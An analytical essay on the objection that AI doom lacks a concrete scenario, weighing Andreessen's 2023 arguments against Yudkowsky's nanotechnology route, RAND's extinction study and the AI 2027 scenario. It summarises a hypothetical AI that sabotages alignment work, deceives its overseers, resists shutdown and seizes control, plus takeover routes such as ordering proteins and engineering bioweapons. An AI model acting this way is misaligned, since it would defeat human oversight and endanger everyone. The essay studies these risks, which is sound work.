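# The objection that nobody has a concrete AI doom scenario, and the replies

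## What Andreessen and his allies asked for in 2023

Some AI researchers and writers believe that AI could cause human extinction, or a permanent loss of human control that would be about as bad. People on both sides of the debate call either outcome "doom". One of the most common objections is that nobody has explained in concrete, testable terms how doom would happen.

In its strongest form, the objection is that governments should not act on warnings about AI doom if the people giving them can't explain how it would happen or name an observation that would change their minds. Astronomers who warn about an asteroid can give its orbit, and epidemiologists who warn about a virus can give its transmission rate, so everyone will be able to see if they are wrong. People who warn about AI have been writing about it for twenty years and want governments to restrict or even halt the research, but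 on this view they still haven't explained how a very clever machine would lead to everyone's death.

The best-known version of the objection is Marc Andreessen's essay *Why AI Will Save the World*, published on 6 June 2023 on the website of a16z, the venture capital firm he co-founded. ChatGPT had been out for six months, and a week before the essay appeared, several hundred researchers and executives had signed a one-sentence statement that ranked extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. In Stratechery's *An Interview with Marc Andreessen about AI*, he told the technology writer Ben Thompson that a "hysterical freakout" had reached Washington and Brussels, and that he couldn't just let it continue.

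The case Andreessen was attacking begins with superintelligence, meaning an AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental tasks. Engineers train a modern AI by adjusting billions of numbers until its outputs score well, rather than writing its goals directly, so it may end up with goals they didn't intend. Alignment is the work of making an AI's goals and behavior match what its makers intend, and an AI that doesn't match is misaligned. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources and with nobody able to switch the machine off. Humans use resources and control the switches, so a misaligned superintelligence with nearly any goal that leaves people out would have a reason to remove them, even if it didn't hate them.

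### Andreessen's argument

Andreessen gives two answers to this, and either could fail without hurting the other.

Andreessen calls the idea that AI will decide to kill humanity a "category error" because it treats AI as a living thing. He argues that animals fight because billions of years of evolution primed them to, whereas AI is mathematics and code that people build, own and control. He says AI has no goals "because it's not alive", and that it will no more come alive than a toaster will.

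His other answer is that the fear is non-scientific. He asks those who hold it what the testable hypothesis is, what would falsify it, and how anyone would know that they were getting into a danger zone. He writes that they mostly reply only that he can't prove it won't happen. He made the same complaint to Thompson about *Superintelligence*, the 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, saying that it had extrapolations running billions of years ahead but no testable hypothesis and no metric for judging one.

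In the passage, Andreessen asks for a test. He doesn't ask for a step-by-step story of how the world ends, a demand that the popular version of the objection adds. A story is a poor substitute for a test, because a writer can make one very detailed and still leave nobody able to check it until its final events happen.

Andreessen also spends more of the passage on his opponents' motives than on either argument. He writes that some of them are paid to be doomers and that the movement as a whole is an apocalypse cult. The literary scholar Alan Jacobs, who annotated the essay, sees no plausible scenario in which AI kills everyone, but he still objected that Andreessen had called people names and never addressed the question.

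### Does a thing have to be alive to have goals?

People who worry about AI use the word "goal" in roughly the thin sense in which a thermostat has the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees. Rob Bensinger, then at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Berkeley group that has warned about AI since the 2000s, counted a system as having goals if it picks outputs that competently steer the world toward particular states. The system needn't be conscious or have a model of itself, and its goal needn't stay the same over time. It's true that AI is "not alive", but a system doesn't need to be alive to have goals in this sense.

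The thermostat example supports the worried side only up to a point. Nobody fears a thermostat, because it doesn't work around obstacles or resist being unplugged. The worried side also has to show that training will produce systems that pursue an aim over long periods and treat interference as a problem to solve. Whether it will is a factual question about how trained systems behave, so neither Andreessen's category argument, which relies on definitions, nor the thermostat example can settle it.

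The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published a reply to the essay in 2023, disputing its claim that AI is "controlled by people" because people build it. He pointed out that the scientists who built the Chernobyl reactor did not want a meltdown, and that the biologists at the Wuhan Institute of Virology did not want to release a pandemic. Wuhan is a weak example, since nobody has established that the virus came from the laboratory, but Chernobyl is enough to show that owning a machine and having good intentions when building it don't guarantee control. It doesn't show that AI could cause extinction, because a reactor fails in one place and doesn't plan.

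Patel also described the technology as potentially more powerful than any human. Andreessen's defenders answered that he had promised only tools to augment human intelligence, and nothing superhuman. That is hard to reconcile with the rest of the essay, in which Andreessen expects AI to help cure all diseases and reach the stars. When he considers machines replacing all existing human labour, he writes that we should be so lucky. He also concedes that AI will help criminals, terrorists and hostile states do harm. The "no goals" argument does not address that danger, because the goals would be human ones.

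Andreessen also told Thompson that the paperclip maximiser thought experiment contradicts itself. In it, an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns the whole world, including people, into paperclips. Andreessen argued that such an AI would have to be brilliant enough to evade every control yet stupid enough to care only about paperclips. The usual reply is the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence and its ultimate goals can vary independently. Andreessen called this a sleight of hand and said that existing chatbots already reason well about morality.

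They do, but arguing about ethics is a skill that a con man may also have. Thompson, who said he mostly agreed with Andreessen, noticed the larger problem, which is that Andreessen also separates intelligence from motive, since he expects a machine with enormous intelligence and no will or drive of its own. In Stratechery's transcript, Andreessen answers with a comparison to the Marxist theory of false consciousness, which doesn't address the problem.

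### Four demands that people run together

"Give us something concrete" can mean at least four things, and an answer to one may be no answer at all to the others.

The most modest request is for a mechanism, the physical or social means by which an AI would do the harm. Andrew Ng, who co-founded Google Brain, raised this in June 2023, when he said he could see no plausible path from AI to human extinction. Andreessen made the same complaint to Thompson as a joke. He imagined a newly created hostile AI in a Sunnyvale laboratory that wants to take over the world, orders chips from Nvidia and learns that they are out of stock. The serious point is that an AI in a data centre depends on factories and power stations that people run, and somebody ought to explain how it would gain control of them. Eliezer Yudkowsky had offered a mechanism a year earlier, in "AGI Ruin".

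A scenario is a described sequence of events that leads from the present to the outcome, with actors and preferably dates. People who make the popular version of the objection are asking for a scenario, and the month-by-month story "AI 2027" later supplied one. A scenario normally contains a mechanism, but a mechanism can be explained without one. For example, a chemist can explain how a gas kills without predicting who will release it.

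Andreessen himself asked for a falsifiable prediction, one that some possible observation would count against. Such a prediction needn't mention how anybody dies. For example, a laboratory could check the prediction "Systems trained in this way will resist shutdown in tests" in an afternoon.

The fourth thing people ask for is explicit reasoning, either as premises and a conclusion or as a model with probabilities in it. The economist Tyler Cowen wanted the model. In 2023 he asked why people so sure of the danger had not written it up formally and sent it to journals, as climate researchers do. The philosopher David Chalmers wanted the premises, and asked whether there was a canonical source for the argument that laid them out. Bensinger wrote some down for him. They concern what he calls STEM-level AGI, an AI with the basic mental machinery to reason about all the hard sciences at about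 human level. In paraphrase:

1. An AI of this kind that understands its situation, and places no value on human survival for its own sake, will by default want to kill everyone if it can.
2. By default it will place no such value on human survival.
3. By default, developers will soon make these systems capable enough to understand their situation and to kill everyone.
4. If breakthroughs in alignment or in global coordination very probably won't come first, then, given the three points above, early systems of this kind will very probably kill everyone.
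5. Such breakthroughs very probably won't come first.
6. So early systems of this kind will very probably kill everyone.

"By default" means unless there is a breakthrough of the kind in the fourth line, and "early" means within five years of when a developer correctly sees that it could build such a system within a year.

This does what Chalmers asked, and it is useful mainly because it shows which premises each critic disputes. Andreessen rejects the first, since he denies that the system will want anything. In a way he also rejects the second, when he tells Thompson that a machine has in it only "what we design into it". Ng objects to the third, which mentions the ability to kill everyone only briefly and gives no means, so someone who accepted the rest of the argument could still reasonably ask how it would happen.

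Cowen doesn't get what he wanted either, because "very probably" isn't a number. If a reader gives premises 1, 2, 3 and 5 a probability of 90 per cent each, assuming each time that the premises before it are true, the chance that all four hold is about 66 per cent. At 70 per cent each, it is 24 per cent. Two people who both find every premise likely can therefore have very different estimates of the probability of doom, usually called P(doom). Bensinger acknowledged that people come to expect ruin by updating on many separate lines of evidence, which differ from one person to the next, rather than by a neat deduction. That is probably an accurate account of how people form beliefs, but it gives a critic nothing specific to refute.

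### Who has to prove what

Much of the dispute is about who bears the burden of proof. Andreessen places it on those who want restrictions. He says they reason that everyone must take precautions, which could extend to military strikes on data centres, because people like him can't rule out a catastrophe. He argues that a demand that large needs more support than a possibility. He told Thompson that the precautionary principle, applied consistently, would have kept humanity from using fire or making microchips, and that engineers should build things, test them, and find and contain the risks, as they always have.

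The worried side puts the burden of proof on whoever builds the machine, as a regulator does with the operator of a nuclear plant. Its main reason is that building, testing and fixing works only if people survive their mistakes. Bensinger adds that there may be little time for it. He thinks humanity would very likely destroy itself within five years of the technology's invention, and possibly within months, rather than have decades to learn from failures with such systems.

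Neither way of assigning the burden of proof seems right for every purpose. Bombing a data centre would require something close to proof. Requiring developers to test for dangerous behaviour and publish the results would need only a credible mechanism for harm, and Andreessen, who believes in testing, has less reason to resist such a rule than his tone suggests. He also doesn't meet his own standard of proof on the benefits of AI, since his essay describes a "material utopia" and gives no test for it. When Thompson told him that he preached humility about the dangers but was unconstrained about the upside, Andreessen replied that the gains would come gradually.

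Thompson also asked Andreessen for the testable hypothesis behind his own view. Andreessen responded by asking whether the AI systems of the day were seizing control of their computers and declaring themselves emperor of earth. Thompson later asked whether anything could change his mind. Andreessen said yes, if an AI started building its own chip plants or developed a fusion generator, or if he died mysteriously and a money trail showed that an AI had hired the hitman.

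Andreessen was half joking, but these signs really would prove him wrong, and he deserves credit for naming them. But most of them would come late. An AI that can build its own chip plant no longer has the dependence on Nvidia that made the Sunnyvale story funny. A competent plotter wouldn't leave a money trail. When Andreessen asked how anyone would recognise a danger zone, he was asking for a sign that appears while people can still act, and his own list has few of those.

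### What Andreessen has said since

Andreessen's firm still promotes the 2023 position. In January 2026 it re-released a16z's *AI Will Save The World with Marc Andreessen and Martin Casado* (2023), a conversation from the same month as the essay, in which he explains why he thinks fears of existential catastrophe are misplaced. In *AI and Accelerationism with Marc Andreessen*, Andreessen and Ellis (2025) discuss effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants AI developed as fast as possible. The firm posted that episode in August 2025, though the recording seems to be about two years older. In it, Andreessen again treats AI as code and compares the AI debate to the one over nuclear power. The e/acc case for speed, which its adherents trace to thermodynamics, does not depend on whether anyone has a concrete doom scenario, though people often count the movement among the sources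 of the "no concrete scenario" objection.

His newer appearances have a different emphasis. According to the summary of a16z's *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an April episode, he now holds that utopians and doomers are both too optimistic about the pace of change, because a world of eight billion people is messy. In May he told the podcaster Joe Rogan that the long-run effect of AI would be overwhelmingly positive (Andreessen and Rogan, *Marc Andreessen on AI, California, and the Future of America*, 2026). The a16z outline of *Beyond P(doom)* (Andreessen and Girishankar, 2026) covers productivity, regulation and competition with China, but not extinction.

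Andreessen has not, in these summaries, withdrawn his claim that the fear of AI doom is a category error. But an argument about pace is different, and a better one to have. The speed of AI progress would not matter if AI could not have goals. If the doomers are wrong only about the speed, their fear makes sense in principle and can be tested against events, which is more or less what he asked for in 2023.

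Other sceptics have addressed the timing. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former employee of OpenAI and Anthropic, told the television journalist Anderson Cooper that the human species might not be here in five years. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist who is not a promoter of the AI industry, replied in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (2026) that this would not happen by 2030, and that constant attention to end-of-the-world fantasies had made AI's real harms worse. Marcus's forecast is more falsifiable than Coxon's, although nobody would be alive to see it disproved. Coxon said only that extinction might happen, so human survival through 2031 would not prove him wrong.

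## The nanotechnology answer of 2022 and whether it could work

At least one mechanism had already been published when Andreessen complained about the missing hypothesis. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, posted *AGI Ruin* on the web forum LessWrong on 5 June 2022, a year and a day before Andreessen's essay. AGI is artificial general intelligence, an AI that can reason about any subject roughly as well as people can.

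The second item on Yudkowsky's list describes how a powerful enough AI could kill everyone. The AI gets onto the internet and orders proteins from commercial suppliers. It then bribes or persuades someone who doesn't know an AI is behind the request to combine them. The proteins form a tiny factory, which builds microscopic machines that copy themselves using sunlight and elements from the air. The machines spread around the world, hide in people's bodies and kill everyone at the same moment.

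In the story, self-copying machines would also let the AI manage without people. Yudkowsky claims that a powerful enough mind could easily become independent of human infrastructure.

Yudkowsky calls the story his "lower-bound model" because a superintelligence could think of anything he can think of and more, so it would do at least this well. The story illustrates what an AI could do, and he isn't forecasting that an AI would choose this route. It supports the lower bound only if the method it describes would work. Yudkowsky accepts this burden when he writes that detailed analysis has found what "definitely look like" physically attainable minimums for nanotechnology, and that these are enough to make his point.

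One early objection has already failed. Yudkowsky recalls critics who doubted that even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold without a planet-sized computer. DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 then learned to predict protein shapes very well on ordinary hardware. Designing a factory out of proteins is a much bigger job than predicting their shapes, but AlphaFold 2's success is a good reason not to call a problem impossible because people find it hard.

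*AGI Ruin* is still a thin answer to Andrew Ng, who wanted a plausible path to extinction. Only one of its 43 items describes how an AI would kill people, in a single paragraph, and most of the rest are about why alignment is hard. For example, Yudkowsky argues that engineers must get alignment right on the first try with a dangerous system, and that good behaviour learned in safe conditions may not carry over to dangerous ones. *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a shorter introduction to the same worry, concedes that the list emphasises open technical problems over the basics.

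### What laboratories have managed

In 2023 a computational physicist who simulates matter at the nanoscale looked into "diamondoid bacteria", Yudkowsky's name for the machines. The phrase had no matches in Google Scholar, and Yudkowsky seems to have coined it in 2021. But it was based on real research into diamondoid mechanosynthesis, which aims to build diamond-like structures by using mechanical force to put each atom or molecule in an exact position. The engineer Eric Drexler developed the underlying theory in the early 1990s. The Nanofactory Collaboration started trying to make it practical in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030.

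Almost everyone in the group worked on theory. In one of its simulations, a tool had to place a pair of carbon atoms on a diamond surface and let go. The better of two designs failed four times out of five, because the atoms tended to come away with the tool. The physicist compared this to laying bricks by gluing your hand to each one and then ripping your hand free. A later paper reported that the same tool worked every time in a more advanced simulation, which the physicist found hard to believe.

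Philip Moriarty of the University of Nottingham led the project's only experimental team. It spent ten months on diamond, got a few blurry images of the surface and moved to silicon, where it operated a tiny mechanical switch. The project faded out in the early 2010s without depositing any carbon atoms on diamond. Moriarty told the physicist that science was "a long, long, loooong way" from Yudkowsky's scenario. He said that in the 33 years since IBM researchers spelled out the company's initials in xenon atoms, nobody had used such probes to assemble even a crude three-dimensional structure.

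The physicist concluded that nanofactories were at least 60 years away at the current rate of research, if they were possible at all. Enthusiasts have a poor record of predicting when the technology will arrive. In 1999, for example, Yudkowsky guessed that it would arrive by 2010.

The blogger bhauth (2023), in *Grey goo is unlikely*, went further and argued that such machines can't outperform ordinary life. At room temperature everything on the molecular scale shakes violently, so a rigid arm can't place parts the way a factory robot does. Chemical reactions need flexible molecules that grip and release, and living cells already use those. On this view, anybody who tried to fix the design would end up reinventing the cell. In *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing*, the charity evaluator GiveWell calls it highly uncertain whether anyone could make machines that copy themselves and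 consume the Earth's resources, and adds that somebody would have to design them deliberately.

All this is good evidence against diamond machines, and against human laboratories building anything similar soon, but it is weaker evidence about what a superintelligence could build. The physicist's estimate of 60 years assumes today's pace of research. The article's discussion of AI covers only about the next decade and assumes that AI doesn't rapidly improve itself, while Yudkowsky's argument is about what happens if it does.

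### Does biology show that it could work?

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares replied at length in *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They mainly argue that tiny self-copying factories already exist. Algae run on sunlight and can double their numbers in less than a day. They contain ribosomes, molecular machines that can assemble almost any protein from genetic instructions.

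Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that life is far from the limits of what physics allows, because evolution can make only small changes that are each immediately useful. A nerve in the giraffe's neck runs from the brain down to the heart and back up to the throat, a detour of several metres that no engineer would design. Aircraft carry ten thousand times as much as the strongest birds. They conclude that an intelligent designer could improve on cells, just as engineers have improved on wings.

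Algae prove that self-copying machinery is possible, which counts against calling the whole idea absurd. But algae have existed for a very long time without killing everyone. Yudkowsky's scenario requires machines that are much better than life in particular ways, and the existence of life can't show that such machines are possible.

The dispute about materials is similar. *Why Yudkowsky is wrong about covalently bonded equivalents*, the physicist's follow-up article, quotes a reply in which Yudkowsky says that flesh is weak because a structure is only as strong as its weakest link. Steel beams joined with Scotch tape are only as strong as the tape, and he thinks a designer could use stronger joints. The physicist had objected that weak bonds are often useful, since a machine that assembles things must be able to release them.

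The two sides disagree less than they seem to. In the discussion under the original article, one defender of Yudkowsky gave about a 50 per cent chance that superintelligences would build some very powerful kind of nanofactory, and about a 5 per cent chance that it would use diamond-like material. He admitted he had more or less made up the numbers. The physicist gave diamond between 0 and 10 per cent, but was over 95 per cent confident that something self-copying and more impressive than bacteria is possible in principle.

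They disagree mainly about how long the work would take. The physicist expects experiments to be the bottleneck. An AI that relies on people in a laboratory can work only as fast as they do, and an automated laboratory would itself take people and years to build. Yudkowsky and Soares regard the problem as mostly a matter of thinking, and don't expect the testing to take very long. AlphaFold 2 partly supports the physicist, because it learned from protein structures that laboratories had spent decades measuring, and nobody has a similar archive for nanofactories. A superintelligence might need much less data than people do, but nobody knows how much less.

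Yudkowsky and Soares no longer rely on the nanotechnology answer. They write that their guess about nanotechnology "isn't critical to the argument", and they deliberately left it out of the takeover story in their book.

### The chess argument

The fallback argument doesn't depend on any particular technology. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, another page of the supplement, Yudkowsky and Soares discuss Stockfish 17, a chess program far stronger than any human. You would have to be as good at chess as Stockfish to predict its moves, but you can easily predict that it will beat you. They think the same is true of an AI acting in the real world, and that the smarter it is, the easier it is to foresee that it will succeed, even though its actions become harder to predict.

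This is a good reply to anyone who thinks a plan must be impossible because nobody can describe it. But people are confident about Stockfish for reasons that don't automatically apply elsewhere. Both players start with equal forces and know the rules, and such programs have beaten people in a huge number of games. If Stockfish started with a king and three pawns against a full set, an ordinary player could beat it. In noughts and crosses, anyone who knows the game can force a draw against any opponent, however intelligent. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* draws a similar lesson, under the heading "superintelligence is not omnipotence", from AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that taught itself chess and could easily beat every grandmaster.

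Planning far ahead also helps little in some games, even for a much cleverer player. AI Impacts' *You can't predict a game of pinball* considers an idealised ball bouncing between three round posts, where a tiny error in the starting position soon ruins any forecast of its path. The real world is partly like this, although a player with good flippers can redirect the ball and so needs to predict its path only briefly.

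The chess argument works only if the stronger mind can win from where it starts, which sceptics dispute. Humanity starts with the power stations, the chip factories and the armies. But people keep giving AI systems more access to computers and machinery because it's useful, whereas a chess player can't talk an opponent into giving up a rook. The argument still needs an estimate of how much an AI would need before it could win, and that depends on the mechanisms it could use.

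Even people who take AI risk seriously have complained about how conversations about doom scenarios go. An advocate suggests nanobots, a critic explains why they are implausible, and the advocate replies that the critic has missed the point because a superintelligence would find some other way. Then the cycle repeats with another mechanism. bhauth, who grants that an AI might have plausible routes to taking over, mocked the switch to another mechanism by asking what happens if the AI finds a friendly unicorn that grants it three wishes.

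Advocates can reasonably fall back on other routes to doom, up to a point, because their claim is true if any one of several routes works. But losing the argument about one route should lower their confidence. If someone is 90 per cent sure of doom, gives nanotechnology as a reason, loses the argument about nanotechnology and is still 90 per cent sure, then their confidence never depended on nanotechnology. Falling back also makes the warning harder to act on, because governments can guard a particular route but not "some other way".

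### RAND's search for a route

In 2025 a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician at RAND, an American research institute best known for its Cold War work on nuclear strategy, looked for ways AI could cause human extinction by more familiar means than nanotechnology. Michael Vermeer, who led the team, described the project in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. They began as sceptics, with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat. One good scenario would disprove this, so it is more testable than most claims on either side.

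They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, not whether it would want to. The collapse of civilisation didn't count, because they wanted to know whether anyone would survive. They examined three threats.

- **Nuclear war.** An AI would need control of the world's weapons, or would have to deceive the people who control them. Even if it fired all 12,000 or so warheads, the team expected some people to survive. The explosions would produce less ash than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs, and there aren't enough warheads to contaminate all the usable farmland.
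- **Pathogens.** An AI would have to obtain or design a disease, produce it and spread it, using either human helpers or capable robots. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The AI would therefore also have to reach communities that had isolated themselves. The team couldn't say whether this was likely, but couldn't rule it out.
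- **Geoengineering.** Ordinary global warming wouldn't be enough, because people could move towards the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide, and a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole planet uninhabitable. An AI would have to organise the manufacturing and hide it from international monitoring.

Geoengineering, the last of these, came closest to refuting the hypothesis. In passages quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the RAND report calls it "a true extinction threat and a potential falsification of our hypothesis", although the team found it unclear how AI would help cause it.

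The team also listed four things an AI would need on any of these routes: the aim of causing extinction, control of the relevant physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep running after the people who maintain it had died. Vermeer concluded that extinction would be immensely hard to bring about and couldn't happen by accident, but that it is "not absurd" to say AI could do it. He thought it plausible that somebody would build an AI with all four capabilities, perhaps unintentionally. He still opposed halting AI development, because people would lose too many benefits to avoid a very uncertain catastrophe.

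RAND's findings only partly support each side. Its sceptics looked for a physical barrier that rules out extinction and didn't find one. They also concluded that killing the last survivors is much harder than killing most people, a difficulty that popular accounts of doom tend to leave out.

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that warns about such dangers, replied in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction* that RAND had asked the wrong question. Conquerors seldom kill everybody. The group noted that the German bombing of Rotterdam in 1940 killed about 1,150 people, and the Netherlands, a country of nine million, then surrendered. An AI that had taken control could cause extinction later, by any means and at any speed. The group also asked why a superintelligence would limit itself to the three methods RAND had thought of.

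The point about control is right, and it matters because permanent loss of control also counts as doom. It also weakens RAND's list of requirements, since an AI that rules over living people can make them maintain its power stations. But Rotterdam is a poor model for how an AI would gain that control. The Dutch surrendered to an army that had already invaded, and the Observatory doesn't explain where the AI's army would come from. It offers a partial answer by suggesting that an AI could manipulate the media and hire people with stolen money. One reader commented that the reply "could have done with a concrete example".

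Nanotechnology has largely dropped out of the popular version of the answer. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* described AI-assisted weapons, attacks on infrastructure, and rogue systems that copy themselves and resist shutdown. It also cited the 2026 International AI Safety Report, which judged that current systems couldn't cause humanity to lose control. According to Axios, to do that they would have to get much better at planning over long periods, hiding their actions and gaining access to real-world systems. Researchers can measure progress on all of these abilities, but not progress toward a nanofactory, because nobody knows how to build one.

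## AI 2027, and the objection that a detailed story is an unlikely one

Yudkowsky's proteins and RAND's three threats are mechanisms without characters or dates. In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a small nonprofit, published a scenario that has both. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the next few years almost month by month, up to the death of nearly everyone in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo used to work at OpenAI, and Scott Alexander is a blogger who rewrote the team's draft to make it more fun to read. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Vice President JD Vance read the scenario.

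### What happens in the story

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company that stands in for whichever real laboratory is ahead. OpenBrain concentrates on AIs that are good at AI research, because each one can help build the next. By early 2026 its model Agent-1 has made the company's progress on training methods 50 per cent faster. Agent-2 triples the pace in January 2027. By September, 300,000 copies of Agent-4 are making a year's worth of progress every week.

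China has far fewer chips. Its government merges the country's best researchers into a group led by one company, DeepCent, and in February 2027 its spies steal Agent-2. DeepCent is then only about two months behind, so whenever somebody at OpenBrain suggests slowing down, others can reply that China will win.

Agent-4 turns out to be misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at difficult tasks, and the trainers could reward honesty only where they could check it. Its goals are to keep doing research, gain influence and avoid being shut down, and it cares about people roughly as much as people care about insects. OpenBrain has asked it to design its successor, Agent-5, and it plans to make Agent-5 loyal to Agent-4.

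OpenBrain comes to suspect Agent-4 of sabotage. An older model finds that adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 makes them better at some alignment tasks, as if they had been using part of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of Agent-4's internal activity suggest that it thinks about deception and takeover even when its work doesn't call for it. Each of these signs could have an innocent explanation. Somebody leaks the safety team's memo to the New York Times, and a committee of executives and officials must decide whether to keep using Agent-4.

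In the "race" ending, the committee votes 6–4 to continue. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which wins officials over with excellent advice and ordinary lobbying. In 2028 it tells the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, and China's AI tells Beijing the same about America. Both countries build robot factories and let the AIs run them. The two AIs then arrange a peace treaty that replaces them with a single AI, Consensus-1, which secretly serves their goals. By 2030 its factories need the land that people live on. Consensus-1 releases a dozen biological weapons that spread unnoticed, triggers them with a chemical spray, and sends drones to kill the survivors.

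In the "slowdown" ending, the committee votes 6–4 the other way. Researchers cut the channel that Agent-4's copies use to coordinate, question the copies separately, catch them in contradictory lies and shut the system down. They then build models that reason in plain English, so people can read their plans, and work up to an aligned superintelligence by April 2028. Humanity survives and becomes very rich, although a small committee controls the AIs and might never give up that power. AI 2027 says this ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, and it doesn't recommend either path.

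AI 2027 is a scenario by any reasonable standard, and it fills a gap in the reply to RAND, which doesn't explain where a hostile AI would get an army. In this story, two governments that fear each other build one for it. Everyone is also competing to supply the AI with chips, which the AI in Andreessen's joke can't buy. AI 2027 says the plot would still work if Agent-5 were only as persuasive as a typical corporate lobbyist, so the story doesn't need an AI that can talk anyone into anything.

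### What the authors claimed for it

The team wrote the first few months of the story, asked what would happen next, and continued until it reached an ending. Then it threw the draft away and started again, many times. The team says it wasn't aiming for a particular ending and wrote the race ending first because that seemed the most plausible. It also ran about 25 tabletop exercises, wargames in which people play the companies and governments, and took comments from more than 100 people.

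For 2025 and 2026, AI 2027 mostly extends existing trends in computing power, training methods and test scores. Its authors have much less confidence in what follows, because by then AI is speeding up its own development. In 2027 the story's AIs go from doing most of a research engineer's job to beating people at everything, and the authors thought this could plausibly happen about five times slower or faster. Once one of these AIs, Agent-4, is plotting, they face the same chess problem as Yudkowsky and Soares. They gave details anyway, because they thought stopping at "the AI would find a way" would lose much of the project's value.

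The title led many people to think the authors expected all this in 2027. They described "one of many possible futures", and 2027 was their mode, the single most likely year. Their medians, the dates with equal chances of earlier and later arrival, were further off because the technology couldn't arrive much before 2027 but might take decades. The copy of the story that Manuel posted on the Effective Altruism Forum gives the authors' dates for a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the best engineer at a leading AI company can do, but much faster and more cheaply. The modes ranged from 2027 to 2028 and the medians from 2028 to 2030. In November 2025 the authors added a note to the website to clear up the confusion.

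### Marcus's lottery tickets and the Linda experiment

Gary Marcus enjoyed the story as a thriller and thought Netflix should option it. But in *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, he called it "a house of improbable longshots" as a forecast. It needs reliable AI researchers, new training methods, particular political decisions and machines with hostile motives, among other things. Marcus supposed that there were eight such conditions, each independent of the others and with a 5 per cent chance. The chance of all eight is then about 1 in 26 billion. He added that the story reminded him of Linda the bank teller.

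Linda comes from an experiment that the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman published in 1983. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, cared deeply about discrimination and social justice, and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates which was more probable, that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. About 85 per cent chose the second. But every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so the second can't be more probable. In general,

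P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A),

and since P(B given A) is at most 1, P(A and B) can never be greater than P(A).

Some of the students may have taken "bank teller" to mean a bank teller who isn't a feminist. In another version, the option was worded to say that Linda was a bank teller whether or not she was active in the feminist movement, and more than half of the people who saw it still made the mistake.

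Tversky and Kahneman also ran a test with scenarios closer to *AI 2027*. In 1982 they asked professional forecasters about the following year. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations. Another estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a subsequent suspension of US-Soviet relations. The second group's typical estimate was about three times as high, because the invasion supplied a reason for the suspension.

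So Marcus has a point about how people read stories like this one. A reader might finish *AI 2027* thinking doom is more likely because the spies and committee votes made it feel real, which would be the Linda mistake. But a story can also change someone's mind for a good reason, by showing them a route to doom they hadn't considered. An arms race that leads governments to hand factories to an AI is such a route, and it doesn't depend on details like the 6–4 vote.

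His point is much stronger than his number, because he chose 5 per cent for illustration and the answer depends almost entirely on that choice. If each of the eight steps has an 80 per cent chance, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all eight is about 17 per cent. At 90 per cent each, it is about 43 per cent. A step can be much more likely once the earlier ones have happened. It may be unlikely that anyone will soon build an AI that is better than every human at AI research, but if somebody does, the chance that it will help build an even better one is surely higher than 5 per cent.

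Marcus also treats a late step as if it were a failed one. He writes that if any of the longshots doesn't arrive on time, the whole timeline moves back, perhaps by decades. A delay would make the forecast wrong, but everyone in the story would still die. A few steps do affect the ending. One is that Agent-3 and its successors think in "neuralese", long lists of numbers that people can't read, instead of in English. AI 2027 concedes that if AIs are still thinking in mostly honest English when they automate AI research, misalignment will be much easier to notice and the story will be more optimistic.

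He also complained that the authors offered no other scenarios. That was a little unfair, since *AI 2027* has two endings, and the group has since written another scenario. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), OpenBrain has two strong American competitors that are only a month behind.

Multiplying steps makes more sense when there are only a few of them and each is broad. One blogger who takes the danger seriously used four: people will build a superintelligence in the next decade (50 per cent), it will pursue long-term goals (60 per cent), they will fail to align it (30 per cent), and it will then kill everyone or do something about as bad (70 per cent). These multiply to about 6 per cent. None of the steps depends on a specific event, such as a theft by Chinese spies or a committee vote. The blogger thought 6 per cent was enough to worry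 about, and compared it to letting a five-year-old drive you on the motorway. The total is low partly because the first step has a ten-year limit. With a 90 per cent chance of superintelligence eventually, and the other numbers unchanged, it rises to about 11 per cent.

### Is doom the unlikely outcome, or is survival?

Under the conjunction rule, the story being unlikely is also not a good reason to reject the general claim. "AI causes human extinction" is true if the race ending happens, but also if something similar happens in 2041 with different companies and a different weapon, so it must be at least as probable as the race ending.

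This gives the worried side little support, because it only sets a minimum for the probability of the general claim. If the story has a one in a million chance, the general claim's probability could be one in a million or 90 per cent. But it does mean a critic can't ask for a detailed scenario and then reject the whole danger because the scenario is detailed. A month-by-month account of AI going well would be just as unlikely to come true. Armies play through invasions of Taiwan without expecting a real war to follow the script, and *AI 2027* defends its exercise in the same way.

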